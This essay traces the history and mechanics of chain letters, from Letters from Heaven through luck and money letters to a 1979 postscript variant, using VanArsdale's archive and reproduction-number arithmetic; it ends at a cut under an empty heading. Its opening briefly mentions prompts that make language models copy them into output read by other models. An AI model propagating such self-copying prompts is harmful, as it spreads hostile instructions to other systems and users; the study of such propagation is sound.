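# Chain letters, hoaxes and email worms as precedents for self-propagating text

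## How a text can get itself copied

A self-propagating text is one whose content causes its readers to copy it and pass it on. The most familiar kind is the chain letter, which contains a request to do this, usually with a promise of good luck for those who comply and a warning of bad luck for those who don't. Such writings have circulated for more than a thousand years. Early writers presented them as messages from heaven. In the twentieth century most were short letters about luck, and people sent them by the billion. Email brought hoaxes that people forwarded by hand, and programs that mailed out copies of themselves. Now that language models (the programs behind AI chatbots) read and send messages, some prompts cause a model to copy the prompt into output that other models or people will read.

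The essay *Chain Letter Evolution* (VanArsdale, 1998) draws on an archive of more than 900 dated letters. It uses a typed luck letter, posted in Birmingham, Alabama, on June 8, 1922, as the model example of its type. Letters of this type are about 66 words long without the list of names, and almost every phrase has some effect on whether the reader makes copies.

The letter starts by asking the reader to copy it out and "send to nine (9) people whom you wish good luck." Nine is the copy quota, the number of copies the reader has to send. VanArsdale suspects that "whom you wish good luck" steers copies towards people who need luck, who are the most likely to take a promise of it seriously.

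The letter then says that an "American Officer" started the chain and that it "should go three times around the world." The officer gives the letter some respectability, though VanArsdale found no copy from before 1921 and no evidence that the officer existed. VanArsdale guesses that the journey around the world helps the letter spread, because a reader who takes it literally will post some copies to distant places, where fewer people have already had the letter and grown tired of it. He compares it to the hooks and parachutes on seeds. He has no direct test of this, but at least one letter-writer of the period had the same idea, and advised readers of a 1905 political chain letter to send one copy nearby and the others as far away as possible.

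The letter also contains a threat, partly in capitals, of bad luck for anyone who breaks the chain. The final sentence sets a deadline of twenty-four hours for sending the copies and promises "some great good fortune" after a wait of nine days. The deadline makes the reader less likely to put the letter aside and forget it. Because of the wait, the copies are in the post well before the reader can find out whether the promise was true.

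Thirty lines of names above the text paired each sender with the next recipient. Readers could see that other people had obeyed, and could avoid sending a copy to anyone who already had one. A cheerful line below the text, about smiling through 1922, was apparently borrowed from a film of that year. Later copyists kept the line and updated the date. It probably did nothing for the letter's circulation, which would make it a rider, a feature that spreads only because it is in the same text as a successful one.

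Burkardt (2014) reproduced a later, related chain letter in slides for a graduate seminar. Unlike the Birmingham letter, it includes a testimonial, a short story about what happened to an earlier recipient. In this one, General Patton received $1,600 after receiving the letter. Nothing in the story states that the letter caused the payment, or even that Patton sent any copies, so readers make the connection themselves.

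### What makes it a chain letter

In his 1966 article "Chain letters: A Folk Geometric Progression", the folklorist Alan Dundes reduced the chain letter to four components. In VanArsdale's paraphrase, they are a declaration that the letter is a chain letter, an instruction to send a specific number of copies (sometimes within a set time), a description of the good things that happen to those who obey, and a warning of the bad things that happen to those who don't. The Birmingham letter has all four.

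Seljamaa (2008), in *Remarks on the Historic-Geographic Method and Structuralism in Folklore Studies*, contrasts Dundes with Walter Anderson, who wrote about Estonian chain letters in 1937. Anderson defined chain letters by their ancestry, as short descendants of the letters from heaven, with the original appeal to distribute the text turned into an order to make a fixed number of copies. Dundes, a structuralist, looked for recurring parts. His approach is more useful for comparing texts across media because it works even when nobody knows a text's ancestors.

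Dundes's list of components has to be applied loosely. *Share This*, a Scientific American essay on chain letters in social media, analyzes a post about Carmen, a girl who died when bullies pushed her into a sewer and whose ghost now comes for anyone who fails to repost her story. The post contains the instruction, the warning and a testimonial about a sixteen-year-old who laughed. It has no declaration, and the only reward for obeying is that Carmen stays away. The post is still plainly a chain letter, though it would not be one without the request and some reason to obey it.

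That also separates these texts from merely popular ones. Science Musings' *May the best meme win* (1997) says the story in a chain letter "carries the incentive for its own transmission." A photocopied joke may travel just as far, but people pass it on because they found it funny and expect their friends to. One way to tell the two apart is to remove any request, promises and threats. This leaves the joke intact but reduces the Birmingham letter to a mention of an officer and a wish that everyone keep smiling.

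Some texts are hard to place on either side of this line. In the 1950s Americans circulated a parody that told each man to send his wife to the man at the top of a list, and reported that one participant had broken the chain and got his own wife back. It has the full form of a chain letter, but nobody obeyed the instructions and it spread the way office jokes do, so VanArsdale doesn't count it. Other texts are mixtures, such as a humorous email with a few lines about luck at the end, and it is hard to know which part made people copy them.

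### The four steps

Dundes's components are parts of a text. Whether they produce any copies depends on the host, VanArsdale's word for a person who reads at least some of a letter and may pass it on. (A language model can also be a host.) Between one host and the next, every copy has to pass four steps:

- **Retention:** the host keeps the text instead of throwing it away.
- **Compliance:** the host accepts the request.
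- **Copying:** the host reproduces the text, fully and legibly enough for the next reader to act on it.
- **Distribution:** the copies reach new hosts.

VanArsdale sorts the contents of luck letters under much the same headings, although his "compliance" also covers sending. Some phrases affect only one step. For example, a note that schoolgirls passed around in 1998 began "You touched this letter so you have to keep it!", which concerns only retention. Threats and testimonials mostly affect compliance. The text must also stay legible. When VanArsdale made photocopies of photocopies, the text was much harder to read after fifteen generations, so a photocopied letter lasts only if somebody retypes it now and then.

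A medium can make some steps in a text's spread automatic. Some people write messages on banknotes that ask the reader to copy them onto other notes. No one throws a banknote away, and spending it passes it to someone new, so the message is kept and distributed without extra effort. VanArsdale points out that the circulation of such a message is therefore weak evidence of how many readers believed it. The same caution applies wherever forwarding takes almost no effort.

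A change that helps one step can also hinder another. *Share This* argues that copying a letter by hand made it more persuasive, because a sender who had gone to that much trouble presumably believed in it. The photocopier made letters easier to copy but, on this account, less convincing. Scientific American offers no figures for the effect, but it is plausible, and it means that easier copying doesn't guarantee more copies overall.

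### When a text spreads

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of new hosts who receive the text because one host received it. If each copy reaches a new host, then

R = copies sent per complying host × share of recipients who comply

The share depends on retention and compliance, and the number of copies depends on the other two steps. Here a complying host is one who sends something. The text spreads when R is above 1 and dies out when R is below 1.

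Suppose a letter has a quota of 20 copies, and 5 in every 100 recipients send the full quota while the other 95 do nothing. Every 100 letters received then lead to 5 × 20 = 100 more, so R is 1 and circulation holds steady. VanArsdale does the same calculation with 10 compliers in 200, and uses the term "growth factor" for what epidemiologists would call R. He chose these numbers for simplicity. The true share of recipients who comply is unknown, and senders are often reluctant to talk about it.

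Small changes in that share have a large effect on circulation. If a sixth recipient complies, 100 letters lead to 120 and R is 1.2. VanArsdale estimates that a round from receipt to receipt takes about a week for letters with a four-day deadline. At that rate, circulation doubles in less than four weeks.

The quota also affects how well a letter spreads. A letter with the Birmingham quota of nine needs one recipient in nine to comply in full to keep circulating, while a letter with a quota of twenty needs only one in twenty. But a demand for twenty copies also puts more people off. VanArsdale supposes that quotas settled near whatever number gave the most circulation, which is reasonable but hard to check.

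Readers may also send fewer copies than the letter demands. VanArsdale found no luck letter that threatened readers who sent too few copies, so a nervous reader could pass on just the one that had arrived. If two of the five compliers in the example do that and the other three send twenty each, they send 62 copies in total and R drops to 0.62. An estimate that assumes every complier sends the full quota can easily make a letter seem to be spreading when it is dying out.

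R also changes over time. People who have recently received one luck letter are less willing to copy another, an effect VanArsdale calls immunization. As a successful letter spreads, more of the people it reaches have already received one, so the share who comply falls until growth stops.

### Copies with differences

R describes how one text fares. Chain letters also changed as people copied them, and some of the changes affected R. A population of texts evolves if it meets three conditions: some copies differ from their parents (variation), copies of those copies keep the difference (inheritance), and the difference affects how many further copies people make (differential copying). A variant is a version that differs from its parent and that people copy in turn.

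A prayer chain of around 1910 shows all three. A copyist wrote "stating" where earlier copies had "starting", and a recipient tried to make sense of the error by adding a date. Cards from 1912, 1914 and 1915 have both the wrong word and a date of receipt, and this version became common. VanArsdale thinks it probably did so because a written date reminded readers of the deadline, whereas readers of an undated card could miss the deadline and later notice that no harm had come of it. Nobody planned this effect, but he believes that most successful changes were deliberate, although their authors often had no idea why they would work.

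The evidence for variation and inheritance is very good, because the letters survive and anyone can compare them. A letter from 1959 and an Australian one from 1997 both contain a story about a person in the Philippines who won money and lost a life. Differential copying is harder to establish. Types of letter appear in the archive, become common and vanish within a few years, and VanArsdale treats this succession as proof that content affects circulation. That seems too strong, because wars and postage rates changed over the same years, riders become more common along with whatever they are attached to, and the archive over-represents letters that newspapers printed or that families kept as postcards. The succession shows that some letters left far more copies than others, but which words were responsible has to be worked out case by case.

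The idea that a text can replicate is older than the archive. The biologist Richard Dawkins coined the word "meme" in *The Selfish Gene* (1976) for a unit of culture that spreads by imitation. Susan Blackmore, in the Times Higher Education Supplement (1999), described memes such as stories, skills and habits as competing for room in people's memories and in books and broadcasts. In 1983 Douglas Hofstadter devoted a magazine column to "viral sentences", which prompt people to repeat them. In *The 'St Jude' mind virus*, a letter to *Nature*, Goodenough and Dawkins (1994) applied the comparison with viruses to a chain letter that Goodenough had received in Vermont that March. The chain letter included stories of a lottery winner and of a man who died nine days after throwing the letter away, and it had St Jude's name at the bottom.

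Many scholars of culture object that people reconstruct ideas in their own minds rather than copying them, but this objection is weakest for a letter that people photocopy. Another objection is to comparing ideas with viruses. Percival, in *Dawkins and Incurable Mind Viruses*, argues that Dawkins plays down the part that truth and logic have in the survival of ideas, and treats people as helpless against infection. Percival writes about religious belief, but his point also applies to chain letters. A letter that asks each reader for twenty copies can keep circulating indefinitely even if nineteen readers out of twenty see through it or can't be bothered, so its survival doesn't show that most readers are helpless.

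## The parts of a chain letter and when each appeared, to 1974

Long before chain letters, some religious texts promised a reward to anyone who copied them. The Diamond Sutra, a Buddhist scripture that survives in a printed copy from 868, promises great merit to people who study it, explain it and "circulate it widely." Smithsonian magazine's *Before Chain Letters Swept the Internet, They Raised Funds for Orphans* describes printed prayers called dharani, which people in eighth-century Japan copied and placed in pagodas to expel "evil karma." According to VanArsdale, one such text appealed to monarchs because it promised the defeat of rebels, and the small pagodas were probably there to preserve the copies. He thinks another sutra's instructions about paper and scented wrapping had the same purpose, which was retention over centuries rather than days.

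Christian Europe had the Letters from Heaven (in German, *Himmelsbriefe*), supposedly written by God or a divine messenger. The oldest one whose full text survives is a Latin letter from the end of the sixth century about keeping Sunday holy. St Boniface called it the "bungling work of a madman or the devil himself." These letters usually commanded readers to observe the Sabbath and promised blessings for believers, punishment for doubters and magical protection for anyone who owned a copy. One version lists the weapons that could not hurt its owner, from spears to pistols. It also tells of a count who could not execute a prisoner because the man had a copy hidden on him.

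Most of these letters asked the reader to "publish" them and did not mention making copies. An English version from about 1795, quoted in Smithsonian magazine, offers forgiveness to whoever "publisheth it to others," even if his sins are as many as the stars. In practice, a few well-placed people, such as priests and newspaper editors, did the publishing. The flagellants, who whipped themselves in public as a penance, had a heavenly letter in 1261 that threatened priests with eternal damnation if they failed to pass the message on to their congregations. When the movement revived during the Black Death, its members added a paragraph about the plague. In the United States, owners of a letter from Jesus asked their local newspapers to print it, and some editors were still doing so in the 1960s. VanArsdale searched two newspaper databases for a phrase from this letter, "fast five Fridays", and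 got 25 matches in one and 72 in the other.

Everyone else could keep the letter, since owning it was supposed to give protection. As a result, people held on to it and rarely copied it. Later luck letters reversed this, and by 1927 one included an instruction not to keep it in the house.

### What the archive can date

Most of the dates that follow come from the collection VanArsdale began in 1973. He found letters by advertising in collectors' magazines, asking folklorists, buying on eBay and, from the end of 2013, searching digitized newspapers. *The Paper Chain Letter Archive* dates a posted letter by its postmark and a printed one by its publication date, unless the article gives a better date. The first appearance of a part is therefore only the latest date by which somebody had thought of it, and a single purchase can make that date earlier. In 2006 VanArsdale bought a prayer chain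 from 1898 that was eight years older than any luck letter he had.

The collection is also a poor measure of how common each kind of letter was. It has 54 luck letters from 1905 to 1909, five from 1960 to 1964 and 53 from 1990 to 1994. Newspapers were much more likely to print the text of a chain letter before 1960, and many early texts survive only because a newspaper printed them. For one type from the late 1920s, 26 of the 28 examples come from newspapers. Editors often left out the lists of names and sometimes changed the wording. Prayer chains from before the First World War are plentiful partly because they went by postcard, and people save postcards and dealers later sell them. The surge in the 1990s is partly due to a folklorist who asked his colleagues for letters on VanArsdale's behalf in 1995.

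The archive has few letters in other languages, although several parts seem to have come from abroad. The table gives the earliest known example of each part and the step that the part mainly serves.

| Part | Earliest known example | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Copy quota | 1888 in charity letters, about 1905 in luck letters | Copying |
| Deadline | About 1905 as a daily task, 1922 in hours | Compliance |
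| Testimonials about money | 1928, in French | Compliance |
| List that drops its top name | 1932 | Copying |
| Payment to the top name | 1935 | Compliance |
| Threat of blindness in the family | 1936 | Compliance |
| "Do not send money" | 1939 | Retention |
| Quota of 20 with a death threat | 1959 | Compliance and copying |
| American luck letter joined to one from Latin America | 1973 | Compliance |

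### Charity letters and the first quotas

In 1888 at least two American charities asked people to give money and copy the appeal. One was raising funds for a Methodist training school in Chicago, whose organizers called the method a "peripatetic contribution box." The other, in December, asked people to send dimes to educate poor white children in the Cumberlands and to mail four copies of the letter to friends. People seem to have begun resisting such letters almost as soon as they appeared. Smithsonian magazine quotes a recipient of the Chicago letter who was "exasperated" because this was the third good cause to approach her in this way. The bibliography of the Paper Chain Letter Archive traces the term "chain letter" to a May 1889 newspaper report that the First Lady, Mrs. Harrison, never hesitated to break the chain.

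Most early charity letters limited how long the chain could run. Each copyist raised a number at the top by one, and whoever reached the stated maximum was to send the donation but no more copies. But some copyists raised the maximum. An appeal for used postage stamps to build a children's ward in Australia was at number 173 of 180 in 1900, and ten years later a much-altered version was still circulating, at 375 of 480. Lines of copies that kept the original limit ended while those with a raised limit continued, so after a few years most letters in circulation had a raised limit.

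Charity letters in the archive have no deadlines. The closest is an 1888 request for a dollar towards Benjamin Harrison's presidential campaign, which asks for two copies as soon as possible. Deadlines came with the luck letters. The earliest evidence of one is from October 1905, when the Catholic diocese of Bayonne, in France, condemned a manuscript that told readers to copy two prayers once a day for nine days and send them to nine people. It promised great joy at the end of the nine days to those who obeyed and threatened the rest with a terrible punishment.

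The oldest luck letter in the archive is an English letter of this type, posted in Leeds, Maine, on January 6, 1906. Its quota is nine copies, one a day, "commencing on the day it is received." There is no separate deadline, but a reader following the instructions has to start at once. The quota is clearer than the old command to publish because it specifies the number of copies, and each person who complies in full reaches nine others. Letters of this type have about 120 words, compared with more than 500 in a typical Letter from Heaven, so a person could fit one on a postcard by hand.

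The number nine may have come from the novena, a Catholic devotion of repeating a prayer for nine days. The 1898 chain that VanArsdale bought is a prayer to St Joseph, which the reader had to give to five people and then repeat for nine days. He suggests that someone turned nine days of praying into nine days of posting letters. Folklorists have more often assumed that luck letters descend from the Letters from Heaven, and some early prayer chains do promise deliverance "from all calamities," but no one has found a letter intermediate between the two types. The quota also has more than one possible source. Besides the American charity letters, letters sent in India in 1893 about protecting cows told recipients to send copies to at least five villages.

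The Maine letter named a Bishop Lawrence as its sender. The real Bishop Lawrence, the Episcopalian bishop of Massachusetts, denied any part in it and received complaints from all over the world. VanArsdale points out that many Catholics would have assumed a bishop was Catholic. By about 1910, a version that did not mention him was spreading.

The Birmingham letter of 1922 replaced the daily task with a limit of twenty-four hours. A 1927 letter, which placed the American officer in Flanders, cut the quota to four and told readers to get the letter out of the house. Other letters of this type ask for "this and four others", meaning the received letter and four new copies. The recipient then sends five letters but copies only four, and the received letter goes back into circulation.

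### Money stories and lists of names

The Maine letter had a testimonial of sorts, about a person who ignored the prayer and met with a "dreadful accident." Copyists dropped it within a few years, and the main American luck letters of the 1920s had no stories. The stories seem to have come back from abroad. A French-language letter circulating in Geneva in 1928 told of two people who won money and one who came to ruin, and by 1930 people in the United States were copying translations of similar letters. One winner's name changed as the letters spread. In Switzerland he was a Mr. Owen, from a place in Victoria. In Indiana in 1930 he was "Mr. DeAlverdyde Cuiba de Victoria", and in Florida the next year the winner was a Mrs. Barnes of Victoria.

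During the Depression, chain letters began to promise prosperity instead of luck. According to one that the folklorist Harry Hyatt collected in Illinois in 1933, Mrs. Sanford won $3,000 and Mrs. Andres $1,000, while Mrs. Howe broke the chain and "lost everything she possessed." The earliest of these letters had a quota of nine copies, but five soon became standard. VanArsdale connects the change with the July 1932 rise in the price of a stamp from two cents to three, which brought the postage for nine letters to 27 cents, or more than four dollars in 2015 money.

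In the 1920s copyists kept adding to the list of names, and a newspaper described a letter with 214 names, all of which the next person was supposed to write out nine times. From 1932 some letters had instructions to remove the top name and add your own at the bottom, which kept the list short and made copying easier. Hyatt's letter has six names with their towns and no request for money.

*The Origin of Money Chain Letters* (VanArsdale, 2014) argues that somebody turned a letter like Hyatt's into the first money chain letter, Send-a-Dime, in March or April 1935. The new letter kept the six names and the quota of five, but gave full addresses and told readers to send ten cents to the person whose name they removed. It promised that when their own name reached the top, they would receive 15,625 letters containing a total of $1,562.50.

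The figure follows from the list. A participant sends out five letters with his name at the bottom. If all five recipients comply, 25 letters have his name one place higher. The next rounds produce 125, 625, 3,125 and finally 15,625 letters with his name at the top, and each recipient of those owes him a dime. This requires 3,905 people in the earlier rounds to send out all five copies. Participants also can't all profit, because each dime that one receives is a dime that another has spent, and each also spends 18 cents on postage, at three cents a letter, to mail the five copies and the dime.

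The letter gave a sum that readers could check themselves and included the question of whether this was worth ten cents to them. It had no threats, testimonials or mention of luck. The sum also survived copying well. It appeared both as a number of letters and in dollars, so a copyist who couldn't read one could work it out from the other. Of the more than 30 copies that VanArsdale has collected, all but one have 15,625. The deadline went up from one day to three. VanArsdale thinks people needed the time to find friends who would agree to take part, which would have raised the share of recipients who complied.

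The Denver Post reported the craze on April 19, 1935. Ten days later the city's mail had tripled, and a restaurant owner who had been away for two days came home to 2,363 chain letters. In Springfield, Missouri, people sold copies of a five-dollar version to each other until, according to the Associated Press, almost everybody had a letter to sell. By the middle of May the Post Office thought the fad was fading. In August the Denver office still had 100,000 undeliverable letters containing more than $3,000.

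VanArsdale believes that one woman wrote the original letter out of charity. Early reports of poor women receiving money fit this, but nobody has identified her. He also searched only in English for an earlier list of this kind.

### Keeping luck letters apart from money letters

After the crash, a person who was sick of money letters might throw away a luck letter without reading it, because many luck letters had a list of six names at the top and asked for five copies, as Send-a-Dime did. A luck letter last signed in Shelby, Ohio, before August 1939 has a new sentence near the end: "Do not send money." This sentence soon became universal in the main line of American luck letters.

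VanArsdale thinks the four words worked as a label, by which readers who only glanced at the page could recognize that this was not another money letter. On this account, it made little difference to circulation whether anyone obeyed them. This is plausible, but the Shelby letter had other new features that might have helped it circulate. It consists of a Flanders letter with a prosperity letter copied out below it, and the list has moved to the bottom. The four words could have spread partly because they were in the same letter as these features. Copyists kept the words even in letters of 1942 that had no list, and so nobody to send money to, which fits VanArsdale's explanation but also fits copying out of habit.

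At least one person tried to combine the two kinds, in a letter from about 1936 that asks for a dime and warns that people who broke the chain had suffered a car accident, a divorce and the loss of a job. Such letters are very rare in the archive. A demand for money with a threat looks like extortion, and VanArsdale suspects that postal inspectors stopped these letters.

### Threats of blindness and death

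On June 5, 1936, a newspaper in Shamokin, Pennsylvania, printed a "Chain of St. Anthony" that asked for 13 copies, one a day. In its testimonials, a woman who obeyed received $26, another made fun of the letter and her daughter went blind, and a third did nothing and lost her home and family. By 1940 the letter was going around on postcards without the saint's name. VanArsdale thinks the name had put off Protestants and drawn criticism from priests. The letter was most common in 1941 and does not appear in the archive after 1945.

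He attributes its success to the threat against a child, which he calls stronger than anything earlier in American chain letters. He overlooks the 1931 letter from Florida, in which a woman lost her only son three days after receiving the letter and failing to send copies. The blindness story does seem to be new in punishing mockery. A reader who laughs at a letter in front of other people may spoil it for them too.

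The post office could stop the postcards, though the same words in an envelope would have gone through, because federal law at the time banned threats visible on the outside of mail. The postmaster of Kingsport, Tennessee, said that his office was removing the cards.

Deaths appeared in an international letter of 1949, which reported that a captain had died 72 hours after receiving it and that a detective who laughed at it had been killed in an accident. The version of the threat that lasted came ten years later, in a letter from Bloomsbury, New Jersey. According to that letter, General Walsh "lost his life 6 days after receiving his copy" while in the Philippines because he failed to circulate the prayer, though he had won $665,000 before he died. Immediately after this story, the letter asks for 20 copies, whereas earlier letters in the same line had asked for five.

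Photocopying doesn't explain the increase, since Xerox introduced its first plain-paper copier that same year. The letter came in a hospital envelope, and the last two people on its list were doctors, so VanArsdale supposes that it first spread among people with secretaries. In his view, the threat and the quota belong together because at least one of 20 recipients is likely to have good luck soon afterwards. That person then has reason to think about the general, who was also lucky but didn't send the letter on.

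We can't tell from the archive which of the two had more effect, because no letter from the period has one without the other. The combination was also slow to succeed. The five-copy letters remained the most common until 1964, and the new type only took over in about 1968, by which time more offices had copiers. These dates are rough because the archive has so few letters from the 1960s.

In about 1973, people began to put two letters on one page. The second was a translation from Spanish that claimed to come from Venezuela and originally asked for 24 copies, possibly because someone had misread a 24-hour deadline. Nobody has found it on its own in English. VanArsdale guesses that someone had received both letters at about the same time and wanted to save on photocopying. The pair circulated in both orders, and VanArsdale's records are inconsistent about which order came first. In his essay,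 he describes the earliest example, from 1973, as having the American letter on top, but the bibliography of the Paper Chain Letter Archive lists it under the opposite order. By 1980 only letters with the American half on top were left, including the one from 1979 with the postscript "It works".

### Five kinds of testimonial

A joined letter that the Library of Congress collected in October 1974 contains all five kinds of testimonial that VanArsdale distinguishes by what happens to the person in the story. Each kind suits a reader in a different situation.

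In a *win* story, someone receives the letter and has good luck. One such story is only that an officer received $70,000. This kind works on readers who have had some luck since the letter came and may feel they owe something in return. In a *comply-win* story, the recipient copies the letter and then has good luck. Constantine Dies had his secretary make 20 copies, and a few days later he won two million dollars in a lottery. This kind appeals to people waiting for a result, such as a lottery draw. The Dies story also gives managers the idea that a secretary can make the copies.

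A *lose* story has only the punishment. In one, Zorin Barrachilli didn't believe the letter, threw it away and died nine days later. These stories work best on people who feel they can't risk bad luck right now because they have a sick relative, a job interview or a son at war.

The other two kinds contain a reversal. In a *win-lose* story, the person has good luck, fails to send copies and then loses what he gained or more, as General Walsh did. Readers who have just been lucky and haven't sent copies will recognize themselves. In a *lose-win* story, bad luck comes first. Carlos Brandt, for example, mislaid the letter and lost his job, then found the letter, sent 20 copies and got a better job. A reader who has missed the deadline and had a bad week learns that it isn't too late to send copies. VanArsdale thinks the reversals are more persuasive because two changes of fortune in a row are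 harder to dismiss as coincidence.

The two halves of the 1974 letter also differ on how luck works. In the older half, luck comes with the letter and the reader owes copies in return, whereas in the half from Latin America the reader has to make the copies first. This contradiction probably helped the letter spread, because readers could follow whichever version they found more convincing.

VanArsdale inferred whom each kind persuades from the texts, without testing it on readers. His main evidence is that the plots stayed the same for decades while the names and sums of money kept changing, which he takes as a sign that the plots got readers to comply. This is weak evidence, because a copyist who can't read a name has to guess, but can usually still follow the story. Plots would therefore outlast names even if the plots had no effect on readers.

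### Deaths on the ninth day

Somebody has almost certainly thrown away a luck letter in disbelief and died soon after, as Zorin Barrachilli does in the letter's story. VanArsdale estimated how often this would happen by chance in English-speaking countries over 25 years. He assumed 250 million adults, each of whom received about ten luck letters in that time and threw away six in disbelief. He used the 1999 American death rate of 877 per 100,000 people a year.

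- Letters thrown away in disbelief: 250 million × 6 = 1.5 billion
- Chance of dying on any particular day: 0.00877 ÷ 365 ≈ 0.000024
- Deaths on the ninth day after throwing a letter away: 1.5 billion × 0.000024 ≈ 36,000

The figure of six letters per person is a guess, and the estimated number of deaths changes in proportion to it. If people threw away only one letter each, there would still have been 6,000 deaths on the ninth day. With six letters each, counting deaths on any of the first nine days raises the estimate to about 324,000. For one person who throws away one letter, the chance of dying on the ninth day is only about one in 42,000.

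Coincidences like these can turn into testimonials without anyone lying. VanArsdale imagines a town where nearly everyone has received the letter. A man dies under a train, and his family finds the letter among his papers. Neighbors say that he broke the chain, somebody adds this to a copy as a note, and a later copyist makes it part of the text. VanArsdale has no documented case of the whole process, and he thinks that some testimonials were invented, including a 1988 story about car repairs. But people do blame deaths on broken chains. In 1985 a woman wrote to the advice columnist Ann Landers that her mother, who had failed to send out a chain letter shortly before her husband died, believed his death was her fault. The daughter couldn't persuade her otherwise.

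By chance alone, people who sent all their copies would die on the ninth day as often as those who didn't, but nobody who wanted the letter to continue had any reason to record those deaths.

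## How one variant replaced all its rivals, 1979 to 2008

In May 1979 an anonymous photocopy of a luck letter arrived at VanArsdale's address in California. It was a joined letter of the kind that had circulated since about 1973. The general who died in the Philippines appeared in the top half and the lottery winner in the bottom half. Below this, somebody had typed a postscript in capitals. Its wording varied a little from copy to copy, and the most common version is "Do not send money. Please do not ignore this. It works."

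Within about two years, every luck letter of this type that VanArsdale collected ended in this way or descended from one that did. He calls this a capture, meaning that the descendants of a single letter replace all competing letters. In his counts below, the joined letters have the American half on top, and the others are either the American half alone or the two halves in reverse order.

| Years | Other letters | Joined letters | Joined letters with the postscript |
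|---|---|---|---|
| 1974–1975 | 14 | 4 | 0 |
| 1976–1977 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 1978–1979 | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| 1980–1981 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 1982–1983 | 0 | 14 | 14 |
| 1984–2005 | 0 | 138 | 138 |

A few of the 160 letters from 1980 onwards lack part of the postscript. In one from January 1982, the postscript has only the sentence about money. VanArsdale counts this letter because it also has several phrases he has otherwise found only in letters with the full postscript, so a copyist probably lost the rest of the postscript.

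Only eight letters date from 1980 and 1981, but all of them have the postscript. If half of the joined letters in circulation had lacked it, there would be only a 1 in 256 chance that eight random letters would all have it. By the same reasoning, the full 160 letters make it unlikely that even one in fifty lacked it. The collection isn't a random sample, since many letters came through the same few folklorists, but there is no obvious reason why folklorists would have received only letters with the postscript.

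The table also shows that letters with the halves in reverse order disappear from the archive after 1975, and the American half on its own disappears after 1977. Both were gone before the postscript appeared, so it replaced only joined letters like the one it was added to.

The postscript seems to have developed in two stages. A letter from January 1979 ends with only the instruction not to send money, and most of its text still has the older wording. The other two sentences came later. VanArsdale thinks one person added them to one letter, because nearly all the later letters share the same peculiar changes elsewhere in the text. If two people had added the postscript to different letters, some of those letters' descendants should have kept the older wording in those places.

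The postscript also survived translation. The Paper Chain Letter Archive (1992) has a Polish letter from that spring that includes all three sentences, in a different order and with the one about money in brackets. In it, the man who throws the letter away dies after nine hours instead of nine days.

### Why the postscript may have worked

VanArsdale's explanation begins with the loss of the name list, which came before the postscript. The first joined letters had a list of names, usually in the middle of the page, that readers were supposed to update. This was little trouble for someone typing out the letter, but it meant that the page couldn't go straight into a photocopier. By 1976 some joined letters had no list. Dropping it also suited people who wanted to send copies anonymously, and made it harder to notice that the page contained two contradictory letters.

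The new postscript, at the foot of the page, repeated the old instruction not to send money. Even someone about to throw the letter away might look there to see who had signed it.

Earlier joined letters ended with an order not to break the chain for any reason whatsoever. This variant kept the order but ended with two milder sentences, a polite request and the assurance "It works", as if an earlier recipient had added a comment. Luck letters from 1927 to 1940 had similar assurances, and advertisers also used the phrase. A money letter of 1978 ended with almost the same claim, and VanArsdale wonders whether the two letters helped each other.

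Nobody tested these explanations on readers. They are sensible, but VanArsdale came up with them after he knew which letter had replaced the others, and he could probably have found equally sensible ones for a different outcome.

### The one-in-a-hundred rule

It may seem unlikely that three short sentences could change many people's minds. According to VanArsdale's one-in-a-hundred rule, they didn't need to. At a quota of 20, as in the earlier example, one more complier in every hundred recipients raises R from 1 to 1.2. Circulation then doubles about every 27 days, and after 18 months of weekly rounds the first 20 copies have become

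20 × 1.2^(540/7) ≈ 26 million letters

That would be one letter for every six or seven American adults in 1980, and about twenty times as many letters as VanArsdale thinks were in circulation. From one source and a few inquiries, he estimates that a typical American adult received at least 12 luck letters between 1970 and 2000. With 180 million adults, this makes about 2.2 billion letters, or roughly 1.3 million a week. Since each round takes a week, that is also roughly the number in circulation at any time. A variant with an R of 1.2 would reach that number after 61 weeks, and its growth would have to slow around then because so many people would already have received a copy.

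Immunization meanwhile reduces the number of older letters. VanArsdale imagines 200 old letters that lead to 200 more because ten recipients send 20 copies each. Suppose one of the ten happens to receive the new variant a week earlier and copies that instead. He doesn't prefer the new one, but he has already sent his copies by the time the old letter arrives, so he throws it away. The 200 old letters now lead to only 180, so their R is 0.9 and their number halves every 46 days. Starting from 1.3 million, about 5,300 would be left after a year and about 20 after two.

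This example leaves out the people who copy the old letter first and then throw away the new one, but the new letter still replaces the old one when they are included. If weariness with luck letters reduces compliance with both versions in the same proportion, both values of R fall, but the new letter's R is still 1.2 times the old one's. The ratio of new letters to old ones therefore grows by a fifth every week. If the new letter starts with 20 copies against 1.3 million of the old one, their numbers are equal after 61 weeks, and new letters outnumber old ones by 99 to 1 after 86 weeks, or about 20 months.

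The archive fits this fairly well, since joined letters without the postscript last appear in 1979. If anything, the change was faster than the rule predicts. The archive already has three letters with the full postscript from 1979, when a variant that started at the beginning of that year should still have been rare. Either the first one went out in 1978, or the variant persuaded more than one extra reader in a hundred.

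### Could it have happened by chance?

Even if all letters were equally good at getting copied, the descendants of one would eventually replace the rest. In each round, some letters would leave no copies and their lines would end, until only one line remained. Geneticists call this drift, and it also happens to surnames in an isolated village. Because drift alone can produce this result, one lineage replacing the others is not in itself evidence that its text was better at getting copied.

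Drift is slow in a large population, however. It goes faster when the number of copies per recipient is very unequal, which we can measure by its variance. If 5 recipients in 100 send 20 copies and the rest send none, then

- average copies per recipient: 0.05 × 20 = 1
- variance: 0.05 × 20² − 1² = 19

In the simplest models of drift, a lineage that takes over by chance needs on average about 2N ÷ variance generations, where N is the population size. With 1.3 million letters, that is 2 × 1,300,000 ÷ 19, or about 137,000 weekly generations, which is more than 2,600 years. The letters with the postscript took over in about 100 weeks.

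The estimate of 1.3 million letters is rough, but only an enormous error would matter. With a tenth as many letters, drift would still take more than 260 years. For drift to take 100 weeks, only about 950 letters could have been in circulation, and an American adult would have had about one chance in 1,700 of receiving any in two years. Yet one arrived at VanArsdale's own address. Drift could also have been that fast if a few people sent huge mailings, but with 1.3 million letters in circulation, each person who complied would have had to send about 26,000 copies.

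So the winning lineage almost certainly had some advantage, though not necessarily in its text. VanArsdale notes that people who pass on one chain letter tend to pass on the next, often to the same friends. A letter that reached a large group of such people early would have done well whatever its last line was. But the older letters must have circulated in many of the same groups, so reaching them early seems more likely to have given the new letter a head start than an advantage that lasted until all the others were gone.

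### Riders on the winning letter

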